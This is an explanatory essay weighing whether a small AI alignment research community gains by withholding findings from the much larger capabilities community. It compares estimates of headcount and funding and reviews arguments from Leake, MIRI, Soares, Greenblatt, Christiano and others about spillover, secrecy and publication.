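# Whether a small alignment community gains by withholding research from a much larger capabilities community

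## The two research communities and the difference in their size

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals people intend and stay safe as they grow more capable. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply. Both are done in the same universities and companies, using the same mathematics, software and computer chips. Far more people do capabilities research, and alignment results can help either group, so alignment researchers disagree about whether to publish their findings. Many publish, but some withhold results, deliberately keeping them to themselves, within one organisation or among people they trust.

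People who withhold research worry about spillover, the capabilities progress that alignment research causes as a by-product (often called a capabilities externality in the literature). The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers from a language model, a separate scoring model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Alignment researchers liked the method because people can often recognise what they want even when they cannot write it down as a formula. Companies liked it because it turns a program that continues a text into an assistant that follows instructions, which customers will pay for.

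Spillover complicates differential technological development, a policy that many alignment researchers would otherwise endorse without much thought. The policy is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002. He wanted to speed up useful technologies in general, but above all the ones that make other technologies less hazardous. His 2019 version put more weight on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. In the original paper, Bostrom also called developments that help attack and defence equally "neutral" for security. By the same reasoning, an alignment result that helped capabilities research as much as alignment research might protect nobody. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen discusses both definitions and doubts that people can apply them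 reliably to new technologies.

### Counting the alignment side

The most detailed public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), posted on the web forum LessWrong. It counts full-time equivalents, each equal to one person working full time. The author listed organisations, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn and output, and then estimated its size by what the author calls "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 70 organisations, 67 of them still active in 2025, with 604 full-time equivalents. Another 49 organisations, which work on policy, governance and advocacy, add about 500. In 2022 the same author had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents.

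Each entry on the technical list is small. Britain's AI Security Institute has 50 people on it, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) has 40, the testing organisation METR has 31, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has 30. Dozens of entries are university groups or start-ups with ten people or fewer. "Technical AI safety" is a wider category than alignment research. Without the organisations that the author files under evaluations, security and forecasting, the total falls from 604 people to 478. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and rational choice would mean for an artificial agent, has eight people at active organisations.

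An exponential curve fitted to the data shows the alignment community growing by 21% a year in technical staff and 24% in technical organisations. The staff figure probably understates recent growth, because the fit assumes that every organisation had its present size from the day it was founded. DeepMind's 30 people therefore already appear in the data for 2010, and inflated early years flatten the curve. The two estimates of 300 staff in 2022 and about 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26% a year, but that figure is biased upward because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one left out.

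The total is more likely too low than too high. One reader noticed that the author had revised the counts for past years only upwards, and inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher than the present count, which would put the technical community at between 900 and 1,200. The author called this a good observation and suggested that the wider list and the change of model might explain the revisions. Elsewhere in the discussion, the author conceded that the method misses people who spend only part of their time on safety.

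An estimate of company staffing also supports the suspicion. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) published what she calls a rough estimate of safety staff at the leading AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's digest of the column, she arrived at about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat adds that the counting method is undisclosed and that nobody has defined a safety role, which might cover alignment research, trying to provoke a model into misbehaving, moderating users, or policy.

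The two counts differ greatly for the same firms. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, while Mentat puts the company's safety team at roughly 200. A few months of hiring cannot explain a thirteenfold difference, so the two must be counting different jobs. The survey's total of 604 includes 85 people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and has no entry for xAI. Replacing those 85 with the larger company figures, which add up to 373, gives a total of about 890. This is near the bottom of the range that the sceptical reader proposed, though some of the added people may do no work that an alignment researcher would recognise as alignment.

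Some sources give higher totals. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* lists 2,000 to 3,500 full-time safety researchers as of 2025, but the site's own check of that claim found that the cited article refers only to "a few thousand" people who work on major AI risks of every kind, which is too broad a group to support a count of alignment researchers.

### Counting the capabilities side

No comparable list of capabilities researchers by organisation seems to exist. The available figures are scattered company headcounts, which include all employees.

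The capabilities field's growth rate is also inferred from proxies, since nobody counted its researchers. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought the field was growing by "more like 30-40% per year", because OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, Anthropic and DeepMind had each more than tripled, and the yearly number of machine-learning papers was doubling about every two years. Doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year, tripling in four years is 32%, and OpenAI's tenfold rise is nearly 80%. The commenter's estimate is therefore at the low end of the evidence given for it.

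Other headcounts show the frontier companies (those that build the most capable systems) growing much faster still. In 2023 The Information reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 staff to 300 within the year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Fortune later put Anthropic at about 2,300, up from fewer than 200 in late 2023. The two outlets' 2023 figures differ, but by either one Anthropic grew at least sevenfold. But Fortune says the new hires include "an army of salespeople", as well as marketing and support staff. And a researcher who leaves a university or Google for Anthropic adds to Anthropic's headcount without enlarging the capabilities community.

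Alignment research is probably falling further behind capabilities research, as is commonly believed, but these data cannot show how fast. If alignment staff grow by 21% a year and capabilities staff by 35%, the ratio of capabilities to alignment staff doubles in a little over six years. At 26% and 30%, which the same evidence allows, doubling takes more than twenty years.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts research outputs instead of people. It covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 DeepMind papers. A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Even if the model sorted every title correctly, the count would mislead, because a company that publishes its safety work and keeps its capabilities work secret would look more focused on safety than it is.

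### Money

Spending on capabilities research is easier to trace than the number of people doing it, at least for Anthropic, which has had to disclose its finances. The company spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, a figure that covers both safety and capabilities research. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, costs even more. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a short analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that compute serves paying customers, so the figure is an upper limit on spending for research compute. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's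 papers for its stock-market listing, finds that it has $131 billion on hand and has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute.

The alignment side has no such accounts. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources* estimates annual funding of $150–400 million and, in the same summary, a funding ratio of 1 to 10,000 between safety and capabilities. Together, these figures imply that capabilities research costs $1.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year, roughly 40 to 100 times Anthropic's entire annualised compute bill. That is implausible, so the ratio deserves no weight. The funding range is shaky too, but even its top end would be only about 2% of Anthropic's research and development spending at the pace of early 2026.

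Headcounts probably understate the difference in resources between the two communities, because a capabilities researcher at a frontier company usually has far more computing power than an alignment researcher at a university. Headcounts also leave out AI agents that do research, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as a bet on AI systems that improve their successors.

### How the ratio depends on who counts

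These numbers are imprecise enough to support a wide range of ratios, and the table compares several. "Other company staff" means the 11,000 employees in Olson's tally minus the 373 in safety roles, or about 10,600. The count of everyone in machine learning and the one-in-ten share are assumptions for illustration, and nobody has measured either.

| Capabilities side | Alignment side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
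| 100,000 people in all of machine learning (assumed) | 604 technical staff in the 2025 survey | about 166 to 1 |
| 10,600 other company staff | 373 safety staff at the same companies | about 28 to 1 |
| 10,600 other company staff | 604 technical staff in the 2025 survey | about 18 to 1 |
| 10,600 other company staff | 890, from the survey and Olson's tally combined | about 12 to 1 |
| 1,060, if one in ten of those staff moves the frontier (assumed) | 604 technical staff in the 2025 survey | just under 2 to 1 |
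| 1,060, on the same assumption | 60, if one in ten alignment staff does work of equal weight | about 18 to 1 |

The whole machine learning field is too broad a comparison for most purposes, because it includes people who forecast electricity demand or sort medical images, and an unpublished alignment idea would rarely have changed their work. Company staff are a better comparison, but the 10,600 include accountants and lawyers, so the ratios in the middle of the table overstate research effort at those four companies. The ratios also leave out all capabilities researchers at Meta, Chinese companies and universities, which makes them too low as measures of the wider capabilities community.

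The last two rows can mislead unless both communities are counted the same way. If only the capabilities community is narrowed to the few hundred or a thousand people whose ideas push AI forward, the alignment community looks nearly as large. But most research communities depend heavily on a minority of their members, and alignment is probably no exception. Counting only that minority in both communities restores the original ratio. The narrow count reduces the gap only if alignment researchers are much more likely than capabilities researchers to produce important ideas, which a headcount can't show.

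Some of the disagreement is about particular organisations. When the same author published *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* in 2022, a commenter looked up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, and found five people on the relevant page. The author had already counted one of them elsewhere, and another did not seem to work on safety. The 2025 survey lists 25 for the centre. The commenter had also heard from a source they trusted that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington, employed well under ten safety-focused researchers. The 2025 survey lists 20 there.

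A better list would settle disputes of that sort, but not where alignment research ends, because sorting work by its aim can give a different answer from sorting it by its effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was alignment research by its aim, but both alignment and capabilities research by its effect. An engineer who stops a model from inventing facts has made it safer and easier to sell. Tests of what a model can do help a government judge a danger, and they also help a company find out which training method worked. Someone who sorts by effect might move a good part of the 604 to the capabilities side, and might equally move some of the 10,600 to the safety side.

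Nielsen found the same problem with protective technologies in general. A missile shield, which looks defensive, also lets a country strike first with less fear of retaliation. Some well-informed people told him that brain-computer interfaces were obviously defensive, and others told him they were obviously offensive. His most awkward example is from Bostrom's original 2002 paper, which listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting because it could help humanity manage other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology. On that view, capabilities researchers were doing protective work. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify the work that way today, and wonders how much such judgements depend on which danger people happen to be discussing. He advises regularly re-evaluating whether a line of work is protective and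 getting independent opinions from people of different backgrounds.

Still, the alignment community is the smaller one in every comparison in the table, usually by a factor of ten or more. If a researcher publishes a result, a few hundred people may use it to make AI safer, while many thousands may use it to make AI more powerful. If the researcher withholds it, the larger community loses any spillover, but it has plenty of other ideas and many people who might find the same result. The alignment community also loses the result, and has fewer people to rediscover it. The question is whether withholding slows the larger community more than the smaller one.

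## The case for withholding

Tamsin Leake, co-founder of the agent foundations group Orthogonal, argues that withholding research slows the larger community more than the smaller one in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), a LessWrong post. She regards nearly every idea about AI, even from people who only want to make it safe, as a potential exfohazard, meaning information that does harm if it spreads, in this case by speeding up dangerous AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, adopted a similar policy in 2018 for partly different reasons.

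### Leake's argument

Leake expects an unaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, so she sees no use in an alignment solution that arrives after one. Alignment researchers therefore need to succeed before capabilities researchers do, but not necessarily as soon as possible.

Leake thinks the alignment community starts at a disadvantage. Building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, because it must also pursue the right goals. The capabilities community also has far more people and money. Leake adds that alignment needs more steps done one after another, a claim that Nate Soares of MIRI has developed into a separate model.

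Worse, Leake argues, most alignment results help both communities, because a design for an aligned AI is only a few changes away from a design for an unaligned one, and people tend to get such details wrong unless they try very hard. She thinks any alignment plan would do harm if someone carried it out badly. She worries most about work that makes AI more understandable or more helpful, since a helpful AI helps anybody who has it. For example, she thinks new insights from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, would only help OpenAI reach disaster sooner.

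Leake wants researchers to publish a result only if it helps alignment more than capabilities. Suppose publishing a result would bring a solution to alignment forward by two months and superintelligence forward by five. The alignment community would lose three months despite having made progress. If the figures were reversed, it would gain three months. The researcher who found the result can use it whether or not it is published, so the benefit of publishing comes only from what other alignment researchers do with it.

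This test follows from the race alone. Leake uses her claims about difficulty, numbers and mixed benefits to persuade researchers that most of their results fail it, but those claims aren't quite enough. A result can help both communities and still save alignment more months than it saves capabilities. Leake also has to show that the typical alignment result saves capabilities researchers more time, which she asserts without trying to measure. And she needs alignment to be behind in the race, not merely difficult. If alignment researchers were going to finish years ahead anyway, some spillover would do little harm.

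Leake allows exceptions. When a reader asked what was good to publish, she named research on what goals to give an AI, as opposed to how to make it adopt them. Her examples included decision theory and corrigibility, the study of AI systems that accept correction. She thought even some of this research could backfire if an irresponsible company used it, as she believes reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Her list also includes a proposal of her own. She may have chosen her field because its research is good to publish, or she may be judging it favorably because it is hers.

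Leake also argues that alignment researchers need other people's ideas less than capabilities researchers do, though she doesn't think they have everything they need. If people who focus on alignment tend to be clearer thinkers, they are more likely to have already worked out what they need, and a published idea would be new mainly to capabilities researchers. This is the weakest part of her case, because judging a danger correctly and solving hard technical problems are different skills. The two would have to be strongly correlated to make up for the extra ideas that alignment presumably takes, since she herself holds that it is the harder problem. When a critic doubted that safety researchers have unusually good ideas compared with people at the top companies, Leake replied that her point required only reasonably good ones.

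Leake expects two excuses for publishing in particular. One is that the idea is already out there. She answers that ideas can be more or less well known. Hardly anyone focuses on the concepts that would help them most, so drawing attention to a neglected technique can lead people to use it. This is plausible, since far more papers appear than anyone can read. But most new papers go unnoticed for the same reason, so her answer is strongest when the author has a large audience or the idea is striking.

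The other excuse is that one person's effect is tiny. Leake answers that a small push in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction, and that many small pushes add up to the total risk. She also denies that researchers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. In her view, each withheld result lowers the risk even if everyone else goes on publishing. This is a good reply to someone who admits that publishing does net harm, but not to someone who means that the spillover is tiny compared with the benefit to alignment, because a result like that passes Leake's own test.

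She concedes that alignment is harder to solve if nobody publishes, but thinks the habit of casually posting results is worse. In 2024 she knew of no infrastructure for sharing research privately, so she advised people to keep theirs to themselves.

### MIRI's 2018 policy

MIRI (2018) announced in a post under the name of Soares, then its executive director, that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, reported that MIRI was the first prominent organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought the step was useful, if only because it would show other researchers what happens when an organisation does this.

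MIRI was working on what it calls deconfusion, which means studying a subject until people can think about it without accidentally talking nonsense. Infinity confused even the best mathematicians of 1700, but a student today can learn to reason about it correctly. MIRI hoped to make similar progress on ideas such as "optimisation" and what it means to aim a powerful AI at a chosen task.

Nobody can predict what else deep insights of this kind will make possible. One of MIRI's mathematical examples was interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. Given a number between 2 and 3, a program that uses it returns bounds of about 1.41 and 1.74, and the true square root must lie between them. The method makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor could publish it without speeding up anybody's neural network. MIRI wrote that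 if alignment insights turn out to be like that, it should spread them as widely as possible.

Probability theory is a more worrying comparison. It was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it can't sort pictures of cats on its own and a programmer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it. An insight into how to make optimisation safe might similarly open a new route to capabilities. MIRI thought it very hard to know what ideas might follow five or ten years later, and concluded that it should delay releases, perhaps for a very long time.

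MIRI added that this danger matters less if artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, is close. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is about to produce AGI, a new theory has little time to change how people build it. Deep learning has advanced greatly since 2018, so by MIRI's reasoning there is less cause to worry about abstract theory now than there was then.

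Waiting may also teach MIRI less than it hopes. People learned what probability theory was good for by using it in many fields over centuries. If a result stays inside one institute, only the staff there can discover what it can be used for, and they have to work out some of the dangerous applications themselves to do so.

MIRI's most unusual reason for withholding research is that secrecy helps its own researchers think. They knew that an alignment insight might turn out to be dangerous, and many of them, including Soares, noticed that they flinched away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet examined. MIRI feared that this kept them from exploring a wide range of ideas, possibly including the answers they were looking for. So it set up closed retreats and rooms, where everyone understood that ideas would not be shared outside without a long and irritating approval process. Researchers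 reported that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming went further. The new policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues before worrying about whether it was safe to make public.

The evidence for this benefit comes from reports by MIRI's own staff, and other differences between a retreat and an ordinary working week may explain what they reported. The benefit also depends on the researcher's beliefs, since someone who never worried about spillover would not have been inhibited by it and might find secrecy merely inconvenient.

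Secrecy also saves the time researchers spend explaining half-formed ideas. Michael Faraday recorded his work on electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same intuitions in a few equations. MIRI thought its own research was at best at the Faraday stage, and that most scientists could reasonably wait for the equations. Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why it wrote them, and he took this as a sign that they had gained little from reading them. The argument works only if someone eventually formalizes the ideas. Maxwell was able to do this because he had read Faraday, so an institute that withholds its notes has to formalize its ideas itself.

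MIRI could release a withheld result later, but it couldn't undo publication. Waiting let it keep the choice of which findings to develop and whom to tell, and it expected to choose better once it knew more. MIRI admitted that waiting gives other people less time to build on a result and may lead them to waste effort finding it again.

Some invented numbers show how close this tradeoff can be. Suppose a result would save alignment four months if MIRI published it now, and there is a 20% chance that it would also save capabilities ten months. Publishing now gains two months on average (four minus 20% of ten). Suppose instead that MIRI waits a year, learns whether the result is harmful, and publishes only if it isn't. If the delay reduces the benefit to three months, waiting gains 80% of three, or 2.4 months, which is slightly better than publishing now. If the benefit falls to two months,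 waiting gains only 1.6, which is worse. Both calculations overstate the gain from waiting, since they assume that a year is enough to settle the question and that no one else finds the result in the meantime.

MIRI said that withholding research would substantially hurt its recruitment, funding, collaboration and outside feedback. It still expected the policy to speed up its own research overall, though the research it withheld later proved disappointing. MIRI was more optimistic than Leake, who accepts that secrecy slows alignment but thinks the delay is worthwhile.

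### Soares's warning about interpretability

In 2023 Soares extended the worry to interpretability, which many people consider the most clearly useful kind of alignment research. He wanted more people to work on it, but argued that researchers who come to understand AI systems well enough to improve them significantly should stop publishing what they learn.

Alignment research could help capabilities researchers more as AI systems grow. If engineers improve these systems largely by trial and error, improvements become more expensive because each trial costs more on a larger system. A researcher who understands why a network fails may then find an improvement for less money than one who has to guess.

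Soares expected that an interpretability field successful enough to matter would stumble on serious capabilities improvements before it made anyone safe, so it would have to go private before it found them. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly help capabilities, and that closing it would stunt its growth. He gave no rule for recognising when to go private, and left researchers to weigh the costs and benefits themselves.

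This position is more moderate than that of Leake, who a year later thought that open interpretability research was already doing harm. It is also harder to put into practice, because researchers have to notice the danger before they publish the result that proves it, and by then they will be used to sharing everything. Soares could also be wrong about the order. Interpretability might, for example, produce a reliable test for deception before it helps anyone train a stronger model. In that case, closing the field early would delay the safety benefit and prevent little harm.

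Soares thought it much more important to stop the open publication of direct capabilities research than to keep interpretability research private, and he told people who campaign for secrecy to start with capabilities research.

### Which reasons depend on the other side being larger

If the alignment and capabilities communities were the same size, most of MIRI's reasons for withholding research would still apply. Researchers would still think more freely in private, published results could not be taken back, and deep insights would have unpredictable uses. Soares's worry about the order of discoveries and Leake's claim that alignment researchers need outside ideas less would also apply.

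MIRI's point about the effort of explaining its research depends on the size of the alignment community. Soares said that the downside of withholding would feel much larger if the rest of the world shared MIRI's confusions and cared about them as much. In 2018 few people did. The alignment community has grown since then, and if some of the newcomers care about the same questions, the downside is larger now.

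Leake's case relies most on the capabilities community being larger, and this point has some merit. If each capabilities researcher who reads a paper has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting a use that its author missed, the chance that at least one of 50 readers spots it is about 5%. With 1,000 readers, it is 63%. An author who can't think of any dangerous use for a result therefore has less reason to be reassured when the audience is large.

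But a larger community also has more ideas, and if it already has more than it can test, another one may save it only days. Its size favours withholding only if it increases the number of people who can exploit a result by more than it reduces the time the result saves them, and Leake's premises don't settle whether it does.

Leake has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the capabilities community being larger. She argues that a single sufficiently capable developer could kill everyone, so people who learn that AI is dangerous have to stop every such developer. She therefore thinks wide access to insights about AI, and even to AI assistants, is probably bad, though she says she isn't sure. She criticizes OpenAI most for turning its language models into a popular product, and less for building them. Her argument would hold even if most people who heard about an idea were careful, as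 long as the idea gave one careless developer a capability they would otherwise lack. It is weaker where the most reckless developers already have everything they need.

### From private secrecy to legal limits

Since 2025, people at MIRI have called for laws restricting what capabilities researchers do and publish. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, defends making it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. It estimates that such a law would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. It recommends that the authorities pursue anyone who still shares results underground as seriously as they would someone enriching uranium in a garage.

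MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for a 2026 conference, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little less than some near-frontier models already take, and monitor those above 10²². These limits wouldn't be enough by themselves, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same computation. The coalition would therefore also restrict research that contributes to frontier AI or makes the treaty harder to verify, drawing on its members' experience with nuclear and chemical weapons research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

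Even if every alignment researcher voluntarily followed Leake's advice, capabilities researchers would lose only the spillover from alignment and would still have everything they publish for one another. The treaty would restrict their own research directly, as Soares had wanted in 2023. But the two kinds of research would still be difficult to separate. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, so an official would have to decide whether a given alignment result also advances AI towards superintelligence. MIRI found that very difficult to predict in 2018, even for its own work.

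## The case for open publication

Most people who replied to Leake disagreed with her. One of them, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, noted that more than ten times as many people seemed to be working on capabilities as on safety, and assumed for simplicity that both groups had equally good ideas. In that case, if every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10%. He supposed that if they all stopped publishing instead, safety research would slow down by 50%.

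Someone who publishes a safety result presumably helps capabilities less than someone who works on capabilities full time, so withholding would slow the larger community by roughly 10% at most. If both communities would finish in ten years at their present speeds, then on Greenblatt's figures withholding would delay capabilities to year eleven at most, and alignment to year twenty.

The conclusion depends on the 50% figure, though, which is only an assumption. If secrecy slowed alignment by 5%, alignment would finish in about ten and a half years, roughly six months before capabilities. But this example favors secrecy, because it assumes alignment research helps capabilities as much as capabilities research does. If the spillover is a tenth of that, withholding delays capabilities by about five weeks and is worthwhile only if it slows alignment by less than 1%.

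The limit also depends on the headcount. There are 18 other company employees for each member of the technical staff counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and at that ratio the limit falls to under 6%. If only one in ten of those employees advances the frontier, and every alignment researcher is still counted, the limit rises to more than half.

Leake said that safety researchers need only reasonably good ideas for withholding to help. But Greenblatt had already assumed in his calculation that their ideas are as good as anyone's, so her reply doesn't answer him. Her argument works only if safety researchers make discoveries that nobody else would soon make, and that raise capabilities or profits far more than the work of people who are trying to raise them. Greenblatt agreed that such discoveries could speed AI up a lot, but doubted that safety research produces them. He thought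 that people who care about safety may well have accelerated AI substantially, mostly by doing capabilities research directly.

One reader offered reinforcement learning from human feedback as a counterexample. Another objected to the method itself, because a calculation with a few percentages ignores what people know about particular discoveries. That objection is fair, but it helps Leake only if the details of those discoveries support her argument, and she gave few details.

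### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, had made a more careful calculation the year before. He was replying to Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by a London AI company. It criticised alignment researchers who excuse capabilities progress by saying that someone else would soon have made it. In a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano estimated the harm from spillover as a fraction of the benefit of safety work:

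harm ÷ benefit ≈ A × B × C

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety divided by the number of all AI researchers. Christiano put it at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.
- B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore spillover when choosing projects, divided by how much they would speed it up if they worked on capabilities directly. His guess was 10%.
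- C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by one month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by one month. His guess was 10.

C is greater than 1 because safety researchers aren't the only people preparing for powerful AI. If it arrives a month early, everyone preparing for it loses a month, including people who write laws or secure computer systems. If safety research is one of ten equally useful kinds of preparation, losing a month of all ten does ten times as much harm as gaining a month of safety research does good. Christiano thought C had been much lower in the past and would rise as the world responded to AI. By that reasoning, a given amount of spillover probably does more harm now than it did in 2023.

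These guesses put the harm at 1% to 10% of the benefit. Christiano then lowered the estimate, because he had assumed that capabilities research was the only thing bringing dangerous AI closer, while safety research was only a tenth of what makes AI safer. Better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people also bring dangerous AI closer, so he put the share of capabilities research below 30%. Multiplying his range by 30% gives 0.3% to 3%, and his own revised figure was about 1%.

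He thought other people in the safety community disagreed with him most about B. Many of them seemed to put it at about 1, or at 10 for good alignment work. The table shows how much the value of B matters when A is between 1% and 10% and C is fixed at 10.

| Value of B | Harm as a share of benefit | After the 30% correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, Christiano's guess | 1% to 10% | 0.3% to 3% |
| 1 | 10% to 100% | 3% to 30% |
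| 10 | 100% to 1,000% | 30% to 300% |

Christiano said that spillover would be worth thinking about if B were 1, and a major consideration in choosing projects if B were 10. B is 1 if safety researchers advance capabilities as much by accident as they would on purpose, and 10 if they advance them ten times as much. A single result might reach 10, but it is hard to believe that a whole field would, since companies that noticed would move their capabilities staff into alignment research.

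Christiano was asking which projects to avoid, but his estimate also applies to publication. If spillover cancels 1% of the value of safety research, withholding everything can save at most that 1%. Withholding is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the value of the alignment community's work by less than 1%, which is hard to meet when researchers can't read one another's results. Avoiding risky topics altogether also does harm. Christiano guessed that giving up 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times worse than scaling everything back, partly because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

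He also thought that crowding limits the harm on the capabilities side. Elsewhere he guessed that 10% more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by only about 3%, because they would duplicate one another's work and progress also depends on compute. That estimate makes Greenblatt's limit of 10% look too high.

### Whether small accelerations add up

Conjecture warned that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution as small, "their marginal accelerations would quickly add up". This is a good reply to a researcher who considers only their own papers, but not to Christiano or Greenblatt, who had already added up the whole safety community's contributions.

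Conjecture also argued that a small early advance has large effects later, because progress builds on itself. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that if capabilities C grow exponentially (dC/dt = kC), an advance that would have taken everyone else a month brings each later milestone forward by exactly a month. For example, if capabilities double every year, a 5% improvement saves about 26 days, whether someone makes it now or in five years.

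Another commenter agreed, but thought that Conjecture's claim might hold if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that the curve reaches infinity on a finite date. With dC/dt = kC², the time left before that date is 1/(kC), so a 5% improvement removes almost 5% of it. That is nearly six months if ten years remain, but only 17 days if one year remains. Early spillover would then be much more harmful than late spillover of the same size. But one can still measure the harm as Shah proposed, by how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same advance, and compounding adds nothing to that figure.

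Christiano thought that early accelerations might be partly self-correcting. Suppose an advance makes AI look a year more advanced today but brings AGI only six months closer, because building chips and training people still take time. Safety researchers lose a year of work with today's systems but gain six months with more advanced ones later. If a month of work on the later systems is worth two months now, the gain offsets the loss. Christiano didn't think the real situation was quite that favourable, and in 2023 he still considered faster progress probably harmful on balance.

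He was much more worried about people who deliberately advance AI to make it safer than about spillover from safety research. Conjecture replied that deliberate acceleration was its main concern too, though it also had a policy of withholding dangerous information. The two sides therefore disagreed less about publication than they appeared to.

The harm may also depend on which companies get the spillover. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario, they take 18 months, or 69 months under a common limit on their research. If each company immediately published every capabilities finding, they would choose the slower pace even without a limit. Each company's findings would advance everyone's systems, so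 none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added.

This only weakly supports publishing alignment research. Even if alignment researchers published their findings, the companies would still keep theirs, and Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals. However, the model suggests that if one company withholds a result that also improves capabilities, it gains a lead and gives its competitors a reason to hurry.

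### Why most ideas change little

Averages are little help in explaining how an idea gets from an alignment paper into a more capable AI system. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who sympathises with caution about publishing, thought Leake greatly underestimated how hard this is. Most AI papers make no real progress. Researchers at the leading companies have their own plans and hear far more proposals than they can try, so they ignore an idea unless it has strong experimental evidence or the backing of someone they respect. According to Gao, the valuable thing is knowing which ideas are correct.

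Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, agreed and pointed to the history of deep learning. Inventors arguably misunderstood why some of the field's most useful techniques worked, while much brilliant work on Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their own parameters, turned out to be basically useless. Newcomers who don't know about the failures may conclude that insight drives progress. They may also overestimate how original their ideas are, since much of the best capabilities research is secret. If they are too frightened to test an idea, they never find out that it doesn't work.

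Chan thought experiments make up most of capabilities work. An alignment researcher who wanted to make a dangerous idea convincing would usually have to train models and measure whether they improved, and would probably notice that this was capabilities research. But Chan advised people to reconsider publishing if, for example, they had found a trick that made training cheaper and confirmed it in small or medium-sized experiments. He also conceded that some fields might publish too readily, and that some work called alignment is basically capabilities research.

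These objections are weakest for ideas that anyone can test easily. Conjecture's example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture says that a small group around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that runs on a language model, knew the technique a few years before it spread, and that the delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano replied that it became popular when models became good enough to benefit, and that anyone who wanted a model to solve mathematics problems would have tried it. Nobody needed a large experiment or a famous name to check it, so Gao's and Chan's obstacles would have offered little protection, though little was necessary if Christiano is right.

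Chan also considered that a very few insights might do nearly all the harm. He knew of hardly any capabilities insights that had come from alignment work, but that is weak evidence of safety if the harmful ones are rare. Suppose one result in a thousand saves capabilities researchers a year and the others save them nothing. Someone who examines a hundred results has a 90% chance of finding no harmful ones, even though the average result brings dangerous AI about nine hours closer. Chan wanted Leake to explain why alignment research should produce such results at all, when most insights about machine learning have proved useless.

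A critic of Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited most of its success to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano thought other methods worked nearly as well. If the critic is right, a large number of harmless alignment papers is little reassurance, because one exception like RLHF could outweigh them all. Even then, it wouldn't follow that researchers should withhold the other 999 results in the example, unless they couldn't tell which one was dangerous.

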